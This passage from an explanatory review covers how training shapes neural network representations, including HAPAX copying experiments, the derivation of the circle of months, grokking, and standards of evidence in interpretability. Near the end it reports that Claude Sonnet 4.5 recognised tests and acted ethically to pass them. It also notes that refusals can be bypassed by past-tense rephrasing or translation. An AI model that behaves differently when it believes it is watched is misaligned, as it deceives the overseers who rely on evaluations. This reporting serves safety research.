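The data can also determine whether a network learns to use its context. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. They found that in-context learning developed more readily when characters came in bursts, meaning that a character was likely to appear again in the same sequence. It also helped to have a few common characters and many rare ones. Natural language has both properties. But bursts help any method that uses earlier examples, so these experiments couldn't show which abilities depend on copying.

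Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, targeted copying more directly. They left the text as it was and changed which tokens counted towards the loss. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the loss at position j if the same pair of tokens has occurred before:

(xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) = (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) for some earlier i

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the second "cat" and the second "sat" don't count, because the pairs "The cat" and "cat sat" have already occurred. The model still receives these words as input. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, which means a word that occurs only once in a text.

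They trained matched models with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens of varied text. HAPAX ignored 31.7% of the tokens. A control run ignored the same number of tokens in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, the control with 93.5%, and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. HAPAX therefore reduced copying because of which tokens it ignored, not how many.

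Next they tested whether the model could still learn from examples in its prompt when it couldn't copy the answer. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, it should answer "Cairo". Şahin and colleagues call such tasks abstractive and used 34 of them, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. They therefore repeated the test with examples that had different answers from the question. A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored near-repetitions, which removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. These are the average accuracies at the end of training:

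| Model | Ordinary examples | Correct answer excluded from examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters, ordinary training | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| 1 billion parameters, HAPAX | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| 1 billion parameters, stricter HAPAX | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| 2.8 billion parameters, ordinary training | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX | 25.2% | 30.3% |

HAPAX greatly reduced copying while keeping most of the abstractive ability. Performance dropped sharply on tasks that require the model to pick its answer from the prompt. For example, the billion-parameter model's accuracy at choosing the first of three words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%.

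The timing is also strong evidence that the models did not need the sudden induction transition to develop abstractive ability. In two further pairs of runs with other seeds, the ordinary models went through the transition by about step 1,600, and their abstractive ability began to rise only after step 3,000. The HAPAX models' abstractive ability rose at about the same time, even though they had no such transition. Someone who saw only the ordinary runs might think that the transition had helped the ability develop.

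However, the right-hand column of the table exaggerates the advantage of HAPAX. Suppose that "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text. If it follows "Mrs" again, HAPAX leaves that position out of the loss. When a later position after "Mrs" does count, the correct token is one that hasn't followed "Mrs" before, so the model can lower its loss by giving "Dursley" a lower probability. HAPAX therefore removes the reward for copying and also rewards the model for avoiding it. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads with the strongest induction-like attention in the HAPAX model, and six of them lowered the probability of the token that an ordinary induction head would copy.

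A model that avoids repeating earlier answers has an advantage in a test whose examples never include the correct answer. On sentiment classification, for instance, the ordinary billion-parameter model scored 64.6% with ordinary examples and 2.7% when none of them had the correct label. It scored so low because it tends to copy labels from the examples. The HAPAX model scored 36.8%, which may partly reflect a tendency to avoid those labels. Vocabulary and grammar tasks, such as forming plurals, give a fairer comparison because the answers rarely repeat. On these tasks, the HAPAX model scored about 40% and the ordinary model about 30% in both versions of the test. So the ability survived, but it's less certain that HAPAX improved it.

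These results also change how we should interpret the smeared-key experiment. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which compares the loss at tokens 50 and 500, improved suddenly in the ordinary models but got worse over training in the HAPAX models. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only from tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden change and did no better than the HAPAX model, so the score had mostly been measuring copying. Smeared keys may therefore have brought forward most of the gain in this score without bringing forward the ability to learn a new task from examples.

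Similarly, a network apparently doesn't need many strong induction heads before it can form function-vector heads, which represent the task in a prompt. Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and abstractive tasks still depended on them, though induction heads may be their usual starting point in ordinary training. The evidence is incomplete because HAPAX didn't remove induction-like attention altogether. One head in the HAPAX model reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model.

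Some of the remaining attention seems to come from the initial weights. Şahin and colleagues gave an untrained copy of the ordinary model the output of a trained layer that contained information about previous tokens. The highest prefix-matching score among the copy's later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of training. The random initial weights appear to give some heads a slight advantage, which partly explains why induction heads form at particular places in a network.

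### Substitutes

A network may learn the same behaviour in a different way when a researcher blocks its usual mechanism. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues added a penalty for the attention pattern of induction heads. In one version, they measured the pattern on random sequences, and the model learned to avoid it there but kept using it on natural text. In another version, they penalised the pattern on the training text. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy because it had learned to collect the information from a neighbouring position.

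They also tried resetting induction heads to random weights whenever their scores became too high. A model with 160 million parameters then formed about three times as many of these heads as usual. The network kept learning to copy as long as the data rewarded copying, so the researchers decided to change the reward instead.

If Şahin and colleagues had stopped at the attention penalty, they could have shown that copying doesn't require the standard induction pattern. They couldn't have shown whether abstractive learning requires copying, because their models were still copying. Researchers running this kind of experiment have to check that the intervention removed the function it targeted, and a low score for one attention pattern isn't enough to show that.

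By contrast, when Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention in BERT, the model found another strategy that lowered the loss for a while but didn't replace the lost grammatical ability. They describe syntactic attention as necessary for that ability, which is reasonable for BERT with its architecture, data and length of training. But other language models may not need the same structure, and BERT might have found a substitute with more layers or a different penalty.

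Varying the strength and direction of an intervention strengthens the case for a cause. Şahin and colleagues mention work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who gave selected tokens more or less weight in the loss of a language model with three million parameters. They could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads by choosing which tokens to reweight. A side effect of the intervention would have to explain changes in both directions to account for these results.

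### One run or many

A training intervention shows what happens when researchers train a similar network under different conditions, but it doesn't fully explain why an existing network turned out as it did. Biderman and colleagues make a related distinction for data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if the model were retrained on reshuffled data, while others estimate how the model from the actual training run depends on each example. The two approaches can give different results because examples seen late in training tend to have more influence.

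Biderman and colleagues point out that someone could find a training procedure that produces the desired result by trying enough settings, without learning why it works. The clamping experiments, by contrast, show which parts of the circuit delay each other and why different changes to the data cause delays.

The most common weakness is the small number of runs. Şahin and colleagues base their main results on one seed per condition. Their two additional seeds showed the same general pattern, with eight or nine strong prefix-matching heads in the ordinary models and one or two in the HAPAX models, but they ran these seeds on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. They present the 2.8-billion-parameter models as a check on scale and leave larger models and longer training to future work.

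Variation between training runs matters more when the effect is small. The fall in copying accuracy from 93.7% to 13.3% is far too large to plausibly be due to the seed, but the difference between 20.6% and 19.5% on abstractive tasks might be. The published margins of error for these scores, about half a percentage point each, reflect only the choice of test questions. They don't include variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from two models. Estimating it for one-billion-parameter models would take a lot of computing, since each run took about 576 hours of computing time on A100 graphics processors, whereas Singh and colleagues could train their network in about seven minutes.

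## Can a learned representation be derived from the data and the training rule?

Training interventions show what a representation depends on. A more ambitious approach is to use the data, the loss and the architecture to derive mathematically which representation training will produce, before anyone looks inside a trained network.

A correct prediction isn't enough because, as Biderman and colleagues note, it could come from fitting a curve to earlier training runs. They give Darwin's prediction of a moth as an example of a better kind. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay nearly 30 cm deep, and inferred that the island must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth over four decades later. A derivation should give a reason to expect a representation, much as the depth of the nectar gave Darwin a reason to expect the moth.

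*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that learned representations can be derived because researchers know the architecture, the data, the loss and the rule for updating the weights, and can measure every weight at every step. But these interact in complicated ways, so researchers usually start with models simple enough to solve exactly.

### From word counts to a circle

Word-embedding models such as word2vec are among the simplest language models. They learn one fixed vector for each word, and training makes the dot product of two words' vectors large if the words often occur near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses these models to derive the circle of months from the text.

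Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. If the two words were independent, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The matrix M measures the departure from this:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

An entry is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Earlier work by Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) showed that word2vec training approximately minimises

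‖WWᵀ − M‖²

where each row of W is the vector for one word. An eigenvector of M is a vector that M only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. With d dimensions available, the best W uses the d eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Anyone who knows M can therefore calculate the embeddings without training anything.

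Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March are as closely associated as June and August. They call this translation symmetry. It makes the months' part of M a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Because every row has the same pattern, multiplying a wave around the year by this matrix can change the wave's size but not its frequency, so the matrix's eigenvectors are sines and cosines.

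A small example with four seasons shows the whole calculation. Give each season an invented similarity of 3 to itself, 2 to the adjacent seasons and 1 to the opposite one:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The matrix has four eigenvectors, written here in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn:

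| Eigenvector | Values | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 |
| Cosine | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 |
| Sine | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 |
| Alternating | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

As a check on the cosine, its product with the winter row is 3×1 + 2×0 + 1×(−1) + 2×0 = 2, which is twice its winter value. The constant eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't distinguish them, and PCA drops it by subtracting the mean. After scaling, the cosine and sine put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These four points lie on a circle in calendar order.

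For the symmetry to produce a circle, the association also has to weaken as the interval between seasons grows, which makes the slowest wave the strongest. If every pair of different seasons had a similarity of 2, the matrix would still be circulant, but its eigenvalues would be 9, 1, 1 and 1. Because the last three are equal, no plane would stand out, and the seasons would lie at the corners of a tetrahedron.

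In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the interval. For a large number of evenly spaced words, the variance of the wave that goes around n times a year is then proportional to

1 / (1 + (πσn)²)

where σ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. The wave with n = 1 gives the circle. The wave with n = 2 is weaker and bends the circle out of its plane into a saddle, like a Pringle. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same calculation gives them an open, rippled curve.

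### Testing the predictions

Karkada and colleagues built their embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months' part of M was close to circulant. The main discrepancy was on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself, and adding the same amount to every diagonal entry doesn't change the eigenvectors or their order. The researchers estimated σ from the word counts alone, without fitting the predicted curve to the embeddings.

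The embeddings matched the prediction in shape and in the relative size of the waves, but usually not in absolute size. One reason is that the simplest version of the theory assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has many. The researchers left May out when they calculated the principal components, because "may" is also a verb.

Other researchers had already found the circle of months, so deriving it afterwards is weaker evidence than predicting it in advance would have been. But the theory also made new predictions. If each principal component is a wave, plotting any two of them against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two vibrations at right angles trace. The embeddings for historical years showed these curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so much text about those years that they aren't interchangeable with others, so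 the symmetry fails there.

The theory also predicted how accurately a linear probe can recover the date from a year's embedding. The probe approximates the date, which is a straight line, by combining waves, and each faster wave available to it reduces the error. In Wikipedia embeddings of years in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, the probe's training error fell at about the predicted rate.

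The researchers also found much the same shapes in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer language model with two billion parameters, for months, historical years and US states. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", May moved gradually to its proper place on the circle over successive layers, but with the word alone it stayed out of place throughout. The theory of fixed word vectors can't explain this correction. The derivation therefore covers only word embeddings, although the shapes in Gemma are similar.

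### A circle without the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often months occur together, and the months' embeddings still formed a circle in the right order, so the circle does not depend on that information alone. Their abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in practice they edited the co-occurrence matrix. They set Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, so that months seemed to occur together only by chance, and calculated new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The dot products between months in these embeddings were close to the co-occurrence values that the researchers had removed.

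The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". An embedding with a limited number of dimensions has to put January near February because both are associated with the same winter words. To make this precise, suppose that each word i is most common at some time of year tᵢ:

P(i | t) = Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g has a peak at 0 and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

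Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the interval. The symmetry thus follows from a hidden variable, the season, that affects many words at once. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of such words. Editing the 144 entries for pairs of months can shift any eigenvalue by at most 24, because no entry of M is larger than 2 in size. With enough seasonal words, the edit makes almost no difference.

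Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation with a much smaller matrix, containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. They removed the month pairs again, and a circle still appeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

This result also limits what experiments that change the training data can show. If a researcher deleted every sentence with two months, retrained a model and still found the circle, co-occurrence could still be the cause. It could be spread so widely through the text that removing its most obvious part has no visible effect. Karkada and colleagues tested this only in word embeddings, so we don't know whether a transformer trained on such text would also learn the circle.

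### When a network has room to spare

The text alone doesn't determine the geometry, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found with a different kind of network. They trained autoencoders on Wikipedia passages, representing each passage by 10,000 zeros and ones that record which words it contains. The network compresses this list, f, to m numbers and then reconstructs it. For word i, the reconstruction is

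f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the direction that represents the word. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, researchers say that the features are in superposition. Their directions can't all be at right angles, so other words in the passage contribute to f̂ᵢ through the sum. This contribution is called interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) dealt mostly with features that occur independently. Interference between such features is noise, which the network keeps small by spreading their directions apart. The ReLU and a negative bias remove what remains. The paper mentioned that correlated features sometimes merge, which suggested behaviour closer to PCA, but it gave no general theory of such cases.

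Prieto and colleagues show that interference between correlated features can help a network reconstruct its input. Suppose two words always occur together and the network represents both in one dimension. If each has a weight of 1/√2, each word's reconstructed value gets ½ from the word itself and ½ from the other, so the reconstruction is perfect. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own dimension, so weight decay favours the shared dimension.

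The first experiment used twelve artificial features with a cyclic pattern of correlations, which stayed the same as the number of dimensions varied. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own direction.

An autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, trained on the Wikipedia passages, formed the circle of months. "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to "December", so finding "December" in a passage helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". If a passage contained all twelve months, their contributions almost cancelled, and the network didn't wrongly reconstruct "Christmas". As the network's size increased, the months moved to separate directions and no longer formed a circle, while the Roman numerals kept an ordered arrangement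 up to larger sizes.

In the theory of word embeddings, by contrast, the circle remains however many dimensions there are. The difference comes from the loss. Word2vec training rewards dot products that match the co-occurrences in the text, whereas an autoencoder is trained only to reproduce its input, and arranging the months in a circle saves space. A transformer is trained to predict which words follow others, which is closer to the word2vec task, but it also has limited space and is often trained with weight decay. Its circle of months could therefore have either cause, or both. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is much simpler than a language model and that they cannot fully explain when each way of handling interference dominates.

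### Circles that come from the task

Small networks trained on modular addition also form circles, but correlations in the input can't explain them. Each pair of numbers a and b occurs only once in the data, so no number is more closely associated with one partner than with another. The same is true of pairs that include the answer c, because for every a and c exactly one b completes the sum. All the pairwise co-occurrences are equal, so M is zero and the theory of word embeddings predicts no structure.

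Prieto and colleagues say that such a network represents the values it needs for a calculation. If it needs the sine and cosine of an angle, plotting one against the other gives a circle whether or not any inputs are correlated. As a second example, they trained a network to output the direction from one American city to another, such as north-west. The network learned a map even though each pair of cities occurred only once, and a linear probe could locate cities not used to fit it, with an R² of 0.98.

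Removing parts of the embeddings confirmed that the networks used these values. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Part of the embedding kept | City directions | Modular addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Only the coordinates or waves | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Everything except the coordinates or waves | 22.4 | 3.1 |

A map of the United States can therefore have two origins. Karkada and colleagues derived one from the fact that neighbouring states occur together in text, while the city network's task required one. To tell such cases apart, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement of the features matches how often they occur together. They leave separating the two origins in more complex models to future research.

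### Why the network stops memorising

A network can solve modular addition in several ways. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, compare these to ways of finding the time five hours after nine o'clock. We can count up hour by hour, compute 14 and subtract 12, remember the answer, or imagine the hand turning. The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed first memorised its training pairs and much later learned to add with rotations. An explanation of how this circuit arose should cover both why the network switched methods and why the new method used rotations.

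Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, address the switch. Their explanation depends on how weight decay interacts with the rest of the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + ½α‖θ‖²

Once a circuit answers every training example correctly, larger logits still lower the prediction loss, but larger weights raise the penalty on weight size. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one, even when both give the right answers on the training data.

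A simulation with two circuits produced grokking only when the generalising circuit was more efficient than the memorising one and training learned it more slowly. The network never generalised when the generalising circuit was less efficient, and it generalised without a delay when both circuits developed at the same speed. The simulation doesn't explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn, because the researchers made it slower by giving it a smaller starting weight.

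The amount of training data should affect the two circuits differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising requires 0.01 units of squared weight per example and the generalising circuit requires 20 units whatever the size of the dataset. Memorising 1,000 examples then requires 10 units, less than the generalising circuit, while memorising 3,000 requires 30, which is more. The two are equal at 2,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size.

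They report confirming four predictions from this account. As the dataset grew, memorising circuits became less efficient, while the efficiency of generalising circuits stayed the same. When they took a network that already generalised and trained it further on a dataset well below the critical size, it went back to memorising, which they call ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay didn't affect how much test accuracy the network lost, because changing it scales the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. Near the critical size, a network's test accuracy rose after a delay but stopped at 83%.

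As far as Varma and colleagues know, nobody had reported ungrokking or this partial form of grokking before. Confirming them is therefore much stronger evidence than a good fit to the original grokking curve, which had several competing explanations. Nanda and colleagues had already suspected that weight decay drives the change. The new experiments show that reducing the data can reverse it, which observing a single run couldn't have shown. But the same account would apply to any efficient method of addition, including one that doesn't use waves.

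### Why sines and cosines

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derived the waves themselves for a simplified network. A network's margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, on the input where this difference is smallest. Multiplying all the weights by a constant can increase the margin, so we compare networks whose weights have the same total size. The derivation relies on a known theorem that, for this type of network, those that minimise the loss approach the largest possible margin as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero. Morwani and colleagues then worked out what a network with the largest margin must look like.

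Their network has one hidden layer and no attention. For inputs a and b, each neuron adds

(u(a) + v(b))² z(c)

to the logit of answer c, where u, v and z are lists of weights. Expanding the square gives the term 2u(a)v(b), the only one that combines the two inputs. If u and v are cosines with the same frequency ω, this term is

2 cos(ωa) cos(ωb) = cos(ω(a + b)) + cos(ω(a − b))

which includes the sum a + b that the network needs. Other neurons with the same frequency but shifted waves can cancel the rest.

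Any list of weights is a mixture of waves, so we still need to explain why a neuron would use only one. Averaged over all inputs, a neuron's contribution to the margin is the sum, over frequencies, of the product of three amplitudes, one each from u, v and z. Suppose the squared amplitudes in each list must add up to 1. If the neuron uses one frequency, it contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it divides its weights equally between two, each amplitude is about 0.71, each product is about 0.35, and the total is about 0.71, so the neuron contributes more to the margin by using one frequency.

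However, different neurons should use different frequencies. With all 56 frequencies for addition modulo 113 weighted equally, the correct answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores the same, −0.5. Morwani and colleagues proved that in every network with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and each frequency occurs in at least one neuron. Their proof assumes that the modulus is a prime p, the hidden layer has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the data include every pair. Networks without such waves can also give every correct answer, but their margins are smaller.

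When the researchers trained such a network on addition modulo 71 with a small penalty, its margin approached the predicted value and each neuron ended up with a single frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* extends the result to sums of k numbers modulo p, for which the network needs at least 2²ᵏ⁻²(p − 1) neurons.

The theorem explains why waves are a good solution, but not why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only 5 of the 56 frequencies. Unlike the network in the theorem, the transformer had attention and ReLU neurons and trained on only 30% of the pairs. It also used ordinary weight decay, which penalises the square of each neuron's size, while Morwani and colleagues penalise the cube. In their network, a neuron twice as large has eight times the output, so it can replace eight neurons of size 1. The penalty on cubes is 8 either way, but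 the penalty on squares is 4 for the one large neuron and 8 for the small ones. Ordinary weight decay would therefore favour fewer neurons, which might be one reason the transformer learned fewer frequencies.

### The end state and the path to it

The theorem about margins describes the best possible network but not how training reaches it, so it can't explain why the transformer needed thousands of epochs to generalise or why it learned those five frequencies in particular. A derivation of this kind would also miss structures left over from an earlier stage of training, such as class-selective neurons in the earlier layers of an image classifier, if the best network doesn't need them.

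Explaining what a model learned doesn't always require the details of how training got there. In *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) taught modular arithmetic to a recursive feature machine, which isn't a neural network and doesn't learn its features by gradient descent. It repeatedly fits a predictor, measures which combinations of inputs affect the predictions most, and gives those combinations more weight. Like neural networks trained on the same task, it improved suddenly and learned features with a circulant structure. This suggests that the wave-like features found in those networks come largely from the symmetry of modular addition, which works the same way from any starting number.

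To explain the path, researchers have to solve the equations of training. Word embeddings allow this. Let s be the strength with which the embeddings represent one eigenvector of M, and λ its eigenvalue. If the embeddings start out small and aligned with the eigenvectors, gradient descent in very small steps gives, with a suitable unit of time,

ds/dt = 2s(λ − s)

Each strength grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off at λ. In the example with four seasons, if all strengths start at 0.001, the constant direction reaches half its final strength at time 0.56, and the two directions of the circle both reach half of theirs at 1.90. Directions with larger eigenvalues develop first. For the months of the year, the circle should therefore form before the weaker waves that bend it into a saddle.

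Some evidence suggests that larger models learn in a similar order. Karkada and colleagues cite Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), Rende and colleagues (2024) and Favero and colleagues (2025) as finding that models learn simple correlations, such as those between pairs of tokens, before correlations that involve more tokens. If so, a transformer could form the circle of months early and only later, if at all, develop circuits that use it.

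For modular addition, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a theoretical paper from 2026, derives how the waves emerge from random initial weights. Each neuron gives only a noisy signal, but together they can identify the right sum, because their different frequencies and evenly spread phases let the errors cancel as in a majority vote. The paper attributes the emergence of the waves to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random initial weights matter for what each neuron becomes. A simplified calculation shows how a small initial advantage can decide the outcome. Because a neuron's contribution is a product of three amplitudes, each amplitude z grows roughly in proportion to the square of its size:

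dz/dt = z²

Two frequencies with initial amplitudes of 0.10 and 0.12 reach 0.5 and 3 at time 8, so a 20% lead grows to a factor of six. The theory can thus predict that neurons will specialise, but not which frequency each one learns, because that depends on the random seed.

### From solvable models to transformers

Each of these derivations leaves out something that transformers have. Word embeddings have no context, the autoencoders don't predict the next word, and the margin theorem applies to a network without attention that trains on every possible question. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares solvable models to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can describe exactly and use to build intuition about more complicated systems. The paper also says that a good theory should be explicit about where it stops applying.

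The circle of months comes closest to closing the gap, because the derivation starts from real text and predicts a shape that researchers also find in real language models. Training transformers on text with altered statistics would test the theory more directly. If December were no more closely associated with January than with June, both in the month pairs and through seasonal words, the theory predicts that the circle would open into a curve with January and December at its ends. If a transformer still learned a closed circle from such text, the circle would need another explanation.

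Even a correct derivation of the circle would not show how a model uses it. Karkada and colleagues mention that circles may help language models with calendar arithmetic, but their derivation doesn't require this. Word co-occurrence is enough to produce the circle, which is consistent with GPT-2 small having one even though it can't do the arithmetic.

Llama-3.1-8B can do much of the month arithmetic, but interventions on it showed that it adds in base 10 and then converts the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues found that most of its mistakes on offsets of up to a year came when the answer passed the end of the year, as in "two months after December". If the model were rotating around a circle of months, that step should be no harder than any other.

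## When is an explanation from training needed, and can large models be given one?

Most people who work with large language models never learn why training produced a particular representation, and often they don't need to. The detector for sleeper agents, for example, worked without that explanation. Developers need evidence from training only for stronger claims, such as the claim that the next model will form the same representation.

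### Five claims and the evidence for them

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about trained models using a three-rung ladder from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a formal theory of causation. Claims on the lowest rung are about whether A correlates with B, and claims on the middle rung are about whether changing A changes B. Claims on the top rung are counterfactual, about whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one.

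In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many authors use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

Counterfactual questions, the top rung, are easier to answer in a neural network than in medicine. A researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is hard to decide what else to hold fixed, because later components respond to the change. Joshi and colleagues leave open when activation patching answers a counterfactual question correctly.

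Their framework takes a trained model as given. To cover origins as well, we can apply the same reasoning to training runs:

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Evidence that falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The information is present | A probe that beats its controls on new examples | A high score without controls |
| The model uses it here | Ablation or patching on these inputs | A successful probe |
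| The model will use it on new inputs | Interventions on inputs of a different kind | More inputs of the same kind |
| Another training run would produce it | Several runs with different seeds | Repeated tests of one model |
| Changing the data would prevent it | Matched runs on changed data | A correlation between the data and the representation |

The third claim is the hardest to establish on a finished model. If a model refuses direct requests through one pathway and requests framed as fiction through another, patching on direct requests will find only the first pathway, however many prompts the researcher uses. Biderman and colleagues suggest testing on inputs that keep the proposed mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that could be mistaken for it.

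The fourth claim needs more runs than one might expect. If a representation appears in all of n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that the share of runs that would produce it is at least

0.05^(1/n)

If every run produces the representation, three runs give a lower bound of 37% on the share of all runs that would produce it, and ten give 74%. To show that the share is at least 95%, a researcher would need 59 runs without a failure.

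For the fifth claim, suppose the representation forms in nine of ten ordinary runs and in one of ten runs on changed data. The data clearly affect how likely it is to form. But we couldn't be certain that a particular model would have lacked it if trained on the changed data, since one of those runs produced it.

Which of these claims someone needs depends on their purpose. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that no single level of description is uniquely the mechanism, and that researchers' goals largely decide which level is most useful. Their argument is about how to divide a network into parts, but it also applies to claims about use and origin. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour today needs the second and third claims, while someone choosing data for the next model needs the last two.

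### The case for a science of training

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to be able to predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when training goes wrong, and design training that reliably produces the properties they want. They contrast this with "fix it in post", the film industry's phrase for leaving problems to editing. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model still had the same bias. Safety training can be similarly shallow. Some models that refuse a harmful request will answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into a language with little training text.

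Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, already predict a model's final loss from its size and computing budget. Laboratories use them to plan runs and to notice when one is going badly. There has also been some progress in predicting which passages a model will memorise. The model's own partly trained checkpoints predict this better than smaller, fully trained models do, but still not well enough. If the predictions improved, a developer could change the data before the model memorised something sensitive.

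Researchers have made less progress on designing training to produce a chosen result. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as official employment statistics do. Matching the training pictures to those statistics isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves the target.

The best reason to want an account of the training process is that it would apply to every model the process produces, whereas a correction made after training applies to one model and developers have to check it again on the next. This reason grows stronger the more often developers train new models.

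### Three objections

One objection is that engineering is enough, since developers have made neural networks far more capable through trial and error, benchmarks and later corrections, with little help from theory. Biderman and colleagues and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* both cite the history of flight, where theory made aircraft design more predictable. An engineer could draw the opposite lesson, because the Wright brothers flew before there was a full theory of aerodynamics. But they relied on careful wind-tunnel measurements of lift and drag, so their example supports controlled experiments on training even if a complete theory is a long way off.

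Biderman and colleagues reply that developers can't use trial and error to anticipate failures they haven't seen, and that success at one scale only partly predicts success at the next.

A second objection is that networks are too complex, and training too random, for a useful theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* accepts that training is complex, but argues that a theory can describe broad statistics without following every weight. Biderman and colleagues add that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes. These replies give more reason to expect a theory of averages, such as the loss, than a theory of particular circuits.

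The third objection comes from interpretability researchers. Neel Nanda, who had led the study of grokking in modular addition, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* with his team at Google DeepMind in December 2025. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for its ultimate goal of making advanced AI safe.

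Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. A team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the activations, without needing to know how the recognition had developed, and the rate rose to about 8%.

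The DeepMind team worked without such tasks when they spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They improved how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, but couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. They learned more from directly testing their prediction that probes built on sparse features would generalise better to unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false.

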